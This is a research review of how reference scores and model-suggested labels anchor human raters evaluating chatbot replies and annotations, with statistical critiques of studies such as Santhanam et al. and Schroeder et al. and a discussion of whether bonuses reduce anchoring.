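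The reported significance level, p < 0.001, also looks too strong. The experiment produced about 23,000 ratings, but they came from only 77 people, and one person's ratings tend to be high or low together. Santhanam and colleagues write that they used one aggregated value per participant, which is the right approach, but the result is hard to reconcile with their subgroup means. Two subgroups averaging 71.19 and 39.65 imply a standard deviation of at least 15.8 across the 18 workers without a reference. Even if all 22 workers with a reference had identical averages, Welch's t-test on the workers' averages, which allows the groups to differ in spread, would give a p-value of about 0.002. If the standard deviation were 20 in both groups, the p-value would be about 0.03, and at 25 it would be about 0.09. The published figure suggests that the test counted a worker's repeated ratings as independent.

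### A pull or a shared unit

A more basic problem with calling the shift anchoring bias is that raters in magnitude estimation are supposed to use the reference number, because it defines the unit. Workers without a reference could write any number and had to invent their own scale.

Suppose that all 18 workers in a group without a reference think the replies deserve about 70%. Fourteen of them write 70, and the other four, who are using a ten-point scale, write 7. The group's mean is then 56. A group with the same opinions that treats 100 as the standard has a mean of 70. The gap is 14 points, about what Santhanam and colleagues found on one screen, although nobody's rating was pulled towards an anchor. Seven slow workers with an average below 40 would fit this explanation quite well. Santhanam and colleagues put their anonymised data online, so somebody could check what range of numbers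 each worker used.

The separate means for readability and coherence can be used to roughly test the two explanations. If the reference changes the unit, it should multiply all the ratings by about the same factor. If it pulls ratings towards 100 with a single *w*, it should move the lower ratings further, because they start further away. On one screen, the overall mean was 1.24 times as high with the reference as without it. Multiplying the separate means without the reference by 1.24 gives 80.4 for readability and 65.5 for coherence, while a pull of 0.34 towards 100 gives 76.9 and 69.0. The actual means with the reference were 83.1 and 62.7. These are closer to the figures for a change of unit, but neither explanation predicts them exactly and the samples are small.

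Coherence ratings also shifted less than readability ratings, whereas anchoring should have shifted them more. Santhanam and colleagues regard coherence as the more subjective question, and most anchoring research finds that anchors move people further when they are uncertain. They had predicted the smaller shift because readability is better defined, but their prediction doesn't fit well with that research.

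The published results fit both explanations for the rise in agreement. Santhanam and colleagues took logarithms of the ratings before calculating agreement, so a worker whose ratings are always a tenth of another's, such as 7 instead of 70, differs from the other by the same amount on every item. One form of the intraclass correlation ignores such constant differences, and another counts them as disagreement. The paper does not specify which form it uses. If it uses the first, a shared unit cannot explain the rise, and a real change in how workers ranked or spaced the replies becomes more likely.

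A reference answer also may not give raters a usable unit. "Half as coherent" has no clear meaning, because coherence lacks the zero point that weight and length have. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a conference abstract that re-analyses about 20 linguistics experiments, reports that ratings made against one reference sentence did not predict ratings made against another. Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable, so they seem to have treated the reference's score partly as a pass mark. Raters may make a similar mistake with a reference scored 100, since many people will read 100 as full marks.

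The human reply might also have changed the ratings. A good one should make weak chatbot replies look worse and lower their scores. But plenty of Reddit replies are off-topic or careless, and a worker who sees one presented as the standard may decide to be lenient. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the text or the number affected the ratings, because the two always appeared together.

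They also used only one reference score, so their design cannot show whether a reference answer with a score of 40 would have lowered the ratings. And since nobody knows what scores the replies deserved, the higher ratings might have been more accurate or less.

### Changing the number, or leaving it out

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers comes closest to changing only the number. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had 40 workers rate chatbot replies in each of four formats. Two of the formats showed workers the same human replies as references. One always gave the human reply a score of 100, while the other calculated the score with a formula, so it varied between conversations. For readability, the formula was Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on a text's word, syllable and sentence counts.

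When the reference answer's score was fixed at 100, agreement was 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence. When the score varied, agreement was 0.83 and 0.81. A six-point scale gave 0.59 and 0.77, and ranking the replies from best to worst gave 0.75 and 0.80.

Agreement fell, although it should have risen if workers were strongly drawn to reference numbers that they shared and that differed between items. Perhaps a unit that keeps changing is awkward to use, or some workers adjusted to it and others ignored it. Santhanam and Shaikh do not report mean ratings, which would have shown whether scores rose and fell with the reference number.

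They report that workers' readability and coherence ratings were much more correlated when a reference was present (0.79 with the fixed number and 0.77 with the varying one) than on the six-point scale (0.1). They reasonably suspect anchoring, but an open-ended scale could have the same effect, because someone who tends to write large numbers will do so for both questions.

Researchers in machine translation have studied the effect of reference texts without scores. Raters often compare a machine's translation with a human one and never see the original. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, argued that the human translation strongly biases them. Twenty-five people judged the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale. Five saw the Chinese source, and the other twenty worked in four groups of five, each with a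 different set of human translations. Agreement was higher between raters who had seen the same human translation (average kappa 0.197) than between those who had seen different ones (0.163).

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analysed these data and found mistakes in the confidence intervals. The original calculation used only 50 random samples, each too small, and then took too narrow a range of the results. After the corrections, the intervals for the two kinds of pairs overlapped.

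The original study also reported that average ratings differed by as much as 0.76 points between groups shown different references. Ma and colleagues found gaps of up to 0.97 points between people who had seen the same reference, so ordinary differences between raters could explain the original gap. They then ran their own crowdsourced experiment and again found no significant evidence of reference bias.

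The translation studies give little reason to think that reference text alone moves ratings by 10 or 15 points out of 100. Both studies could have missed a small effect, since overlapping intervals do not prove that there is none. Translation is also a special case, because a good translation has to mean the same as the reference, whereas a good chatbot reply can differ completely from the human one.

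### An experiment that would separate them

The simplest improvement would be to stop asking for proportions. If every rater uses a scale from 0 to 100 with a written description of several points along it, everyone has a unit before any reference appears. The experimenter could then assign raters at random to five groups:

- no reference
- a reference answer without a score
- a score without the answer ("another reply to this question received 40")
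- the answer with a low score, such as 40
- the same answer with a high score, such as 90

Comparing the second group with the first shows how the text affects ratings. The third group shows whether a number affects ratings when raters cannot see the answer that received it. The last two groups see the same text, so any difference between their ratings comes from the number. Dividing that difference by 50 gives the anchoring index.

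A difference between the last two groups would not prove that raters had changed their opinion of the output. Someone who sees a mediocre answer scored 90 may reasonably conclude that the developer wants generous marks. Raters should therefore also choose between pairs of the outputs they have scored, as a check for scale distortion. Some of the outputs would also need trusted expert scores to show whether the reference made ratings more accurate.

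Magnitude estimation with high and low reference numbers would be harder to interpret. A rater who uses the method correctly and thinks an output is 60% as good as the reference would write 60 when the reference is worth 100 and 30 when it is worth 50. A rater who ignores the instruction, thinks in marks out of 100 and is pulled towards the reference with a *w* of 0.3 would write 72 and 57. The first rater's scores differ by 30 points and the second's by only 15, so a large difference between the groups would be a sign that raters were following the instruction more than a sign of bias.

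The experiment would also need more people. If raters' averages have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 14-point difference between two groups 80% of the time takes about 32 raters per group. Detecting an 8-point difference, roughly the size of the difference on separate screens, takes about 98 per group. Santhanam and colleagues had between 18 and 22. They planned a larger study to separate the effect of the text from that of the number, but one search in October 2026 found only Santhanam and Shaikh's short summary of the original experiment.

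### When the best rating is known

A laboratory-style experiment from the University of Liverpool and Technische Universität Berlin avoids the problem of the missing true score. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) asked 246 people to rate the quality of an imaginary product by moving a slider with no numbers on it. A marked interval on the slider always contained the true quality, which was equally likely to lie anywhere inside, so the best answer was the middle of the interval. One of each participant's twelve rounds determined the payment, which rose by one euro cent for each pixel closer the rating was to the true quality. Participants received no feedback between rounds.

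Three groups saw a suggested rating that they could accept or replace. The suggestion was at the top of the slider for one group and at the bottom for another. The third group worked in teams of five, and the suggestion was their team's average rating from the previous round. That average was useless because each round had a new interval. A fourth group rated without a suggestion. A fifth did the same slider task with no mention of ratings and aimed for the middle.

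The fifth group rated almost exactly at the middle. People who rated without a suggestion were slightly generous even though it cost them money, going too high by 2.7% of the interval's width on average. After adjusting for reasoning and statistical ability, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf found that the high suggestion added another 3.4% and the team average another 4.3%. On an interval 200 pixels wide, the high suggestion would raise the rating by about 7 pixels. The low suggestion did not lower ratings; if anything, they rose slightly.

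For the team average, *w* was about 0.08, far below the 0.34 for the chatbot replies. Averages above the best answer pulled ratings up, with a weight of about 0.10, while averages below it had no clear effect. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf cite earlier research on performance reviews in which low anchors also had less influence than high ones. The chatbot experiment tested only a high number, and a low one may not have an equal and opposite effect.

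The 0.08 may be slightly too low, because the main analysis leaves out 122 ratings from people who had accepted the suggestion unchanged, and these are the most completely anchored answers. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf report that including them does not change the results. The paper's breakdown of the 122 adds up to only 68.

They describe the effect of the high suggestion as persistent, but the evidence for this is thin. The effect, relative to the group that saw no suggestion, was 5.5% of the interval's width in the first six rounds and 1.4% in the last six. This drop narrowly misses statistical significance, so the effect may have faded or held steady. Twelve rounds is also far fewer than the hundreds of items a paid rater may judge. Santhanam and colleagues do not report how ratings changed over their 50 conversations.

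The slider task is much easier than judging a chatbot's reply. Participants could see the range of sensible answers, and anyone who understood the rules could work out the best one. The suggestions at the ends of the slider always lay outside that range. A rater looking at a reference score has no such range or best answer to check it against, which is a reason to expect a stronger pull on real rating screens. But part of the difference between 0.08 and 0.34 may be due to everyone in the slider task using the same scale.

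## Labels and scores suggested by a model

Unlike a reference answer, which gives raters something to compare an output with, a suggested label is already a model's judgement. Once a rater accepts or edits it, it enters the dataset as a human judgement. *DALL* (2026), which describes a labelling system built partly on language models, notes that people increasingly check or correct a model's labels instead of producing every label themselves.

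When a model suggests labels or scores, the finished dataset rarely shows how much of the judgement was the rater's. A rater who accepts a wrong suggestion (undercorrection) leaves the same record as one who examined the item and agreed.

### Pre-filled labels before language models

In the early 1990s, the team behind the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels, had a program guess each word's part of speech and then had people correct the guesses. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports that labelling from scratch in that project took twice as long as correcting the program's guesses, doubled the disagreement between annotators and produced about 50% more errors. Many later projects copied the correction method.

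Fort and Sagot tested how accurate a model's suggested labels had to be to help annotators. They trained eight versions of a tagging program, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and had two annotators correct the output. Only the worst version slowed the work noticeably. With the best version, each annotator took about 2.5 minutes to correct ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten from scratch.

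The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator. The weaker annotator improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best program, and improved slightly even with a program that was only 81.6% accurate. That poor program lowered the stronger annotator's accuracy from 98.1% to 95.8%, or about 12 extra errors in 523 words and punctuation marks. Fort and Sagot attributed these errors to lapses in concentration. With the best program, the stronger annotator's accuracy hardly changed, but the errors became more systematic and matched the program's tendency to label past participles as adjectives.

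Two annotators and 50 sentences are too few to establish much. The labels were also scored against the Penn Treebank, which people had made by correcting a program's output. Fort and Sagot thought the stronger annotator's unaided labels were better than this answer key.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) designed a better test in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out which word depends on which, and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Five trained students took randomly assigned roles for each sentence. One labelled it from scratch, another corrected those labels, a third corrected Turbo's output and a fourth corrected RBG's. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. Berzak and colleagues used the three sets of corrected labels as separate answer keys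 and graded both parsers against each. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right type of link.

| How people made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a person's labels | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers score almost the same on the human key, but each beats the other by 3 to 4 points on the key made from its own output. Each also scores higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, because the parsers have some tendencies in common. Grading a model against labels that a different model suggested therefore removes only part of the advantage.

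Higher scores could also mean that the parsers prevented human mistakes. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from, and preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. That share rose to between 74% and 85% where a student had approved a label that only one parser had proposed. Where both parsers had proposed the same label, the human key had little or no advantage.

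### Four hundred crowdworkers and a list of themes

Judging what a speaker means is closer to rating a chatbot than parsing is, since parsing has detailed rules and usually a right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested model suggestions on a task of this kind. Their preregistered experiment collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people on Prolific. The texts were 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and 200 from similar conversations in Boston about local problems. Annotators ticked every theme that applied, from a list of 20 for New York and 41 for Boston. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

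A control group saw no suggestions. For the New York quotations, three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had proposed. One saw them listed under the text as "Suggested tags", another as "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested boxes highlighted in colour. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston quotations.

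The table shows the share of the model's suggested labels that the crowd in the New York experiments also chose. The column without suggestions compares the unaided crowd's labels with GPT-4's.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions, three displays | Llama suggestions, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

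All three displays roughly doubled the overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's at the usual threshold of three annotators. Complete agreement was highest with the highlighted boxes, at 38%. If the crowd would have chosen the same 40% of GPT-4's labels anyway, it adopted between 68% and 78% of the rest.

Some of those additions may have been improvements. People overlook themes that apply when they face a long list of checkboxes, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, found that a model identified some labels the annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that a dish did not look vegetarian.

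Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per New York quotation, compared with 54 seconds without them. But the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment cannot show that suggestions slow people down. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed test questions about as often as the control group, although those questions checked only basic understanding.

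The shift would have changed an analyst's conclusions about the conversations. Without suggestions, the crowd found only 4 quotations in which the speaker based health decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, the crowd found 19, making it tied for second most common.

### Grading a model with labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to measure how well the models did the task. Their measure, the F1 score, compares a model's labels with an answer key and runs from 0 (no matches) to 1 (a perfect match). For a single theme,

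F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (labels given by the model + labels in the answer key)

Suppose that a model assigns a theme to 20 quotations, an unaided crowd assigns it to 10, and they agree on 3. The model's F1 score is 6/30, or 0.20. A second crowd sees the model's suggestions, assigns the theme to 20 quotations and agrees with the model on 15 of them. The model's labels are the same as before, but its F1 score is now 30/40, or 0.75.

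The real results are similar to this invented case. GPT-4's average score across the 20 New York themes was 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. GPT-4's largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.76, on a theme about health education by community organisations. On a theme about life after the pandemic, its score stayed at 0.81.

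When a developer has people review a model's labels and then reports how often the model matches the reviewed set, the model has influenced the answers it is scored against. A high score may mean that the model is good or that the reviewers accepted its suggestions too readily. To tell which, the developer needs some labels from people who never saw the suggestions.

A second model is a weak substitute for people who label without a model's help because, as with the parsers, models can share tendencies that people do not have. Llama's average F1 score was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above either model's score against the unaided crowd's labels.

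### Four experts and four interviews

Specialists might be harder to sway than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts in international policy to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. The part of the study that measured agreement used four interviews, averaging 44 paragraphs each. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and a different one with GPT-4's labels already on the screen, so every interview had one expert in each condition.

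The experts' average agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. These figures are not the percentage of labels on which the experts and the model agreed. The table gives each expert's results, with reading speed in words per minute.

| Expert | Kappa without suggestions | Kappa with suggestions | Speed without | Speed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
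| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | Excluded | Excluded |

All four experts agreed more with the model when they saw its labels, but the increase ranged from almost nothing to 0.55. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ from a test that treats each paragraph as a separate observation. A paired test on the four experts' own figures gives a p-value of about 0.09. It is plausible that seeing the labels raises experts' agreement with the model, especially given the crowdworker results, but four people are too few to show how large the effect is for experts in general.

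The experts worked 133.5% faster on average with suggestions, excluding the fourth expert because of interruptions. Choi and colleagues link this speedup to agreement with the model. The individual results don't support the link very well, because the expert who sped up most was the one whose agreement barely changed.

Raters who carefully check every suggestion from a model can still overlook what it failed to suggest. In an earlier stage of the study, two experts drew up a list of topics after seeing GPT-4's list, and mostly merged or deleted its entries. They finished with 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided finished with 27. When all four met to agree on a final list of 20, they included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, among them policing and surveillance.

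### When following a suggestion is a mistake

Greater agreement with a model is a mistake only if the labels get worse, and neither Schroeder's team nor Choi's had an outside standard to check this. Factual questions make it easier to study. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took sentences that already had trusted labels, all written by Google's Gemini models, and had people on Prolific judge whether they were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

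The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was right about 60.5% of them. Unaided raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together were correct on 86% of the sentences it got right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were correct on 79.3% and 64.0%, respectively. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

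Splitting the results in this way separates useful advice from undercorrection. If the model is right a proportion *p* of the time, showing its label makes ratings more accurate overall when

*p* × (gain where the model is right) > (1 − *p*) × (loss where the model is wrong)

If seeing a model's suggestion raises raters' accuracy by 15 points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 when the model is wrong, the model must be right more than 57% of the time for the suggestions to help overall. Showing suggestions can therefore help on easy items but do harm on hard ones, where the model is wrong more often and developers most want a human opinion.

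A model's help also becomes less useful as raters improve. By a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. The full display, including the verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate than raters who worked alone.

For subjective judgements, whether raters are wrong to adopt a model's suggestion depends on what the ratings are for. If raters stand in for the developer, in Coyne's terms, a suggestion that follows the developer's guidelines well may improve their ratings. If the developer wants to learn what people prefer, a rater who copies the model doesn't provide that information, even if the score is reasonable.

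Subjective tasks sometimes have a partial standard. Community workers wrote the New York list of themes and labelled quotations with it, so comparing the crowd's labels with theirs could show whether suggestions moved the crowd towards or away from what the workers had in mind. There is often not even a partial standard for a preference between two chatbot answers.

### Critiques and scores for generated text

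Some of the closest evidence on model outputs comes from evaluation contests. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied trained judges who rated whether sources gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them in AI-written answers. The judges matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw the label first.

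Judges worked from scratch on 22 topics and with the label on the screen on 14 others, so easier topics may account for some of the difference. Thakur and colleagues also had another person judge from scratch 537 of the cases where the original judge and GPT-4o disagreed. When the original judge had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. When the original judge had seen the label, the figures were 52% and 37%. The original judges were probably wrong in many of these disagreements, often because they had missed something in a long passage.

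This check could not detect undercorrection, though, because it sampled only disagreements, and a judge who accepts a wrong label agrees with the model. Finding these cases would require new judgements of items on which the judge and the model had agreed.

A model can also mark possible errors and leave the score to the rater. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a model mark likely errors in a translation before a person edited the marks and gave a final score. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the team reports that quality held up and raters relied little on the model. Marked errors may be safer than a suggested score because raters can check each one against the text, but they may still overlook an error because the model didn't mark it.

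AI developers are also interested in using this kind of help for training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing raters model-written critiques, and warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive answer. Jain and colleagues mention an earlier system, CriticGPT, which outperformed individual people but did no better with people's help than it did alone.

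None of these experiments shows how suggestions affect the preference data used to train a reward model. Thakur's and Zouhar's teams collected judgements to evaluate systems. Jain and colleagues want to improve the human feedback used in training, but their experiments measure the accuracy of the ratings, not their effect on a trained model.

### Anchoring, trust or saved effort

Raters may accept a model's suggested label or score for at least three reasons, though researchers often call all of them anchoring. The suggestion may shift their judgement towards it even if they have no reason to believe it, which is anchoring in the strict sense. They may think the model is probably right, which becomes automation bias if they trust it more than its record justifies. Or they may know or suspect that the suggestion is wrong but decide that changing it is not worth the effort.

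Average ratings cannot show whether all raters moved partway toward a suggestion or some copied it and the rest ignored it. Suppose that raters would give an output 60 and a model suggests 80. If every rater moves 30% of the way, they all write 66. If 30% of them copy the suggestion and the rest ignore it, the average is also 66, and the anchoring index is 0.3 in both cases. The individual ratings distinguish the two, with a single cluster in the first case and a spike at exactly 80 in the second. In Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's slider experiment, some people copied the suggestion, and the team average still pulled the ratings of those who had not. This check does not work for a label such as "partial support", because a rater can only accept or reject it.

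A spike in ratings at the suggested value shows that raters copied it but doesn't explain why, and a partial shift toward it may be a sensible use of advice. To test whether trust is the reason, an experimenter could show the same suggestion to randomly assigned groups of raters and tell one group that it came from a model, another that it came from a colleague, and a third that a computer drew it at random. Trust would be hard to credit for any shift toward the suggestion in the third group. The experimenter could also vary the model's accuracy in practice rounds, since raters who follow a model because they trust it should follow it less after seeing it make mistakes.

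Schroeder and colleagues' experiment included a small version of the first test. Naming AI as the source made little difference, but crowdworkers who saw an unexplained list of "suggested tags" may well have guessed where it came from. Berzak and colleagues hid the source more thoroughly, and their students still kept too many of the parsers' choices. The students had also approved human labels under the same conditions, so blind trust in machines doesn't convincingly explain that result.

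Jain and colleagues' results point more towards persuasion. When the fact-checker was wrong, its verdict significantly reduced accuracy if it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not on its own. The result for the verdict alone was close to the significance threshold, so the experiment may have missed a smaller effect. If the verdict itself caused most of the drop in accuracy, adding reasoning should have mattered less.

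Effort is easier to manipulate. Experimenters can start with a blank form, so that accepting a label takes as many clicks as changing it, or require raters to give a reason either way. Schroeder's plain-text displays came close to a blank form, because annotators had to tick the suggested boxes themselves. They still ticked them, so saving clicks cannot explain the shift, although saving thought might. Another test is to pay a bonus for correct labels, which should make checking more worthwhile. Beck and colleagues tried this in an experiment with tables of companies' emissions.

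Some projects have already changed their workflow. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's label only after the annotator has chosen one, and cites Schroeder's and Choi's studies as the reason. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, gives people two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion. Both arrangements make it harder to approve a label without forming an opinion, though neither removes trust in the model.

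## Whether paying for accuracy reduces anchoring

In most experiments, paying people for accuracy has done little to weaken anchoring. Pay ought to help if raters accept a poor suggestion to save effort, because trying harder should move their ratings further from the anchor. Large bonuses do seem to increase effort, but the main cases in which pay has weakened anchoring are tasks where people know whether the anchor is too high or too low, and raters often don't know this.

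### Decades of small bonuses

Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that payoffs for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, and most later experiments produced the same result. Wright and Anderson (1989), in *Effects of situation familiarity and financial incentives*, tested whether familiarity with the situation or performance-linked pay reduced anchoring in probability judgements, using three experiments with 336 business students. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, describe Wright and Anderson's result as a marginally significant exception to the usual finding that motivation makes no difference.

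In a 1999 review, Camerer and Hogarth concluded that higher pay alone had not eliminated violations of rationality in any replicated study. That is a fairly weak claim, since a bonus could halve a bias without eliminating it. Chapman and Johnson went further in a 2002 review, writing that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all".

Epley and Gilovich (2005) argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* that the effect of incentives depends on where the anchor comes from. A provided anchor is a number that someone else supplies, like the number on the wheel of fortune. A self-generated anchor is one that people think of themselves because they know it is close but wrong. For example, someone who can't remember when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forwards. In two experiments, incentives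 and warnings about anchoring both affected answers that started from self-generated anchors, but not answers that followed provided ones.

A suggested score on a rating screen is a provided anchor, so these results give little reason to expect a bonus to reduce anchoring much. Part of the evidence has since weakened. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's work, of which one failed and the other had mixed results. Those attempts concerned warnings, mental load and people's enjoyment of thinking, so they neither support nor weaken the finding about pay.

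### A bonus worth a month's income

Most of the early experiments compared no bonus with a small one, so the bonuses may have been too small to reduce anchoring. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this possibility with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where their budget could cover bonuses larger than a typical student's monthly income.

There were four kinds of problem, including anchoring, and each student worked on two of them. The last digit of a student's phone number determined the anchor. Students with a digit from 0 to 4 typed in the first two digits of their birth year (19 or 20). The others typed in 100 minus those two digits (81 or 80). Whether a student got a low or high anchor was therefore random, and the students could see that it was.

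The students then said whether a quantity was more or less than their number, and estimated the quantity. One question asked how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. All the true answers lay between 0 and 100, and the students could only give estimates in that range.

An estimate within 2 of the truth could earn a standard bonus of 130 shillings (about $1.30) or a large one of 13,000 shillings (about $130), depending on the session. Each student answered two anchoring questions, and the experimenters picked one at random to pay out. The median student reported a monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Allowing for differences in prices and incomes, Enke and colleagues compare the two bonuses to $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States.

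Students did work harder for the large bonus. They spent about 98 seconds on each anchoring question with the standard bonus and about 24 seconds more with the large one. This 24% increase was the smallest for any task, and the average across all tasks was 39%.

The extra time did not weaken the anchoring. With the standard bonus, the estimate rose by an average of 0.49 points for each extra point on the anchor. (Because nearly all the anchors were close to 20 or 80, this slope is almost the same as the anchoring index, which uses medians instead of means.) With the large bonus, the slope was 0.017 higher, with a standard error of 0.08. A 60-point difference between anchors therefore moved the average estimate by about 29 points with the standard bonus and about 30 with the large one. Students with the large bonus were also no less likely to give the anchor itself as their answer.

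A real but moderate benefit remains possible. The 95% confidence interval for the change in slope runs from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.17. A fall of 0.14 would bring the slope down to 0.35 and the 29-point gap down to 21, so even the most favourable end of the interval leaves more than two-thirds of the pull in place. (The paper gives its bound for anchoring as 17 percentage points, but that figure matches the end of the interval at which the bonus makes anchoring worse.)

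The interval is wide because only about 300 of the 1,236 participants contributed to the comparison between the standard and large bonuses. About 615 students answered anchoring questions, and roughly half of them did so in an earlier part of the experiment that offered no bonus. Enke and colleagues would have needed around five times as many students in that comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 in the slope.

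The interval may also be slightly too narrow. Enke and colleagues offered everyone in a session the same bonus, but their standard errors account only for correlation between each student's two answers. If some sessions attracted different kinds of students from others, the real uncertainty is greater.

The slopes with no bonus and with the standard bonus differed by only 0.004. This comparison is weaker than the one between the standard and large bonuses, which used random assignment. Every student answered the unpaid questions before the paid ones, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a difference.

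The longer response times suggest that the students believed the offer, and about two-thirds of them later recalled the exact amount. The results were similar when Enke and colleagues looked only at answers from students who recalled the amount correctly.

The findings surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, experimental economists and Harvard students with advanced training, to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the large one. Their predictions for anchoring were among the least accurate.

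### Why more thought did not help

The large bonus clearly improved performance on only one task, a pair of trick questions, where it raised the share of correct answers from 38% to about 48%. In one of the questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think it costs 10, which would make the total 120.

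Enke and colleagues point out that the tempting answers to these questions are fairly easy to disprove. A student can find the mistake by spending another half-minute adding up the prices. Someone who has guessed that sunlight takes 60 minutes to reach Jupiter has no similar way to check. The students may have sensed this, since they were hardly more confident in their answers when the bonus was large.

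Rating involves both kinds of problem. A rater can look up a date in a chatbot's answer or run its code, and more raters might well do so for a bonus. But checking won't settle whether a helpful, slightly long-winded answer deserves a 6 or a 7, and a displayed score probably has the most influence on judgments like that.

Enke and colleagues also present their result as evidence against Lieder's theory that people stop adjusting when further thought isn't worth the time. The result does seem to count against a simple version of the theory. In the earlier example, the rater stopped when another step of thought would remove less than 3 points. If a bonus a hundred times larger lowered that threshold to 0.03 points, the rater would take nine steps instead of two, and *w* would fall from 0.25 to about 0.002. The Nairobi experiment found no drop close to that size.

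The payment rule somewhat weakens this evidence against the theory, because students earned the bonus only if their answers were within 2 points of the truth. A student who thought harder and cut an error from 30 points to 15 earned nothing extra. A bonus that rose steadily with accuracy would have rewarded partial adjustment and might have led students to adjust more.

### Knowing which way to move

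Simmons and colleagues offer a different reason why paying for accuracy so often failed to reduce anchoring. Motivated people who reconsider an estimate may move it back towards the anchor if they are unsure which direction to adjust, whereas researchers had assumed they would move it further away. Suppose you have to estimate the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the figure 500,000. You have no idea, so you guess 520,000. If somebody then offers to pay you for accuracy, you may well worry that you adjusted in the wrong direction and return to 500,000.

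They checked whether people think like this by asking 179 undergraduates to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after seeing a figure of 1,200 miles. Some students were told that the true distance was less than 1,200 miles, while the others had to decide for themselves whether it was more or less. The students then said whether their own estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Of those who were told the direction, 51% thought they had moved too little from the anchor rather than too far, compared with 27% of those who weren't told.

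If that is right, paying for accuracy should make people adjust more only when they are sure which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues tested this prediction in four more experiments (2, 3a, 3b and 5).

In Study 2, 249 undergraduates answered ten general-knowledge questions. One asked for the length of the Mississippi, with an anchor of either 1,200 or 3,500 miles. Half of the students were told whether the true answer was above or below the anchor ("The length of the Mississippi River is greater than 1,200 miles"), and half were not. Some had a chance to win $100 for being the most accurate overall. Among students who were told the direction, the prize moved estimates further from the anchor and reduced the anchoring index on all ten questions. It made no clear difference among the others.

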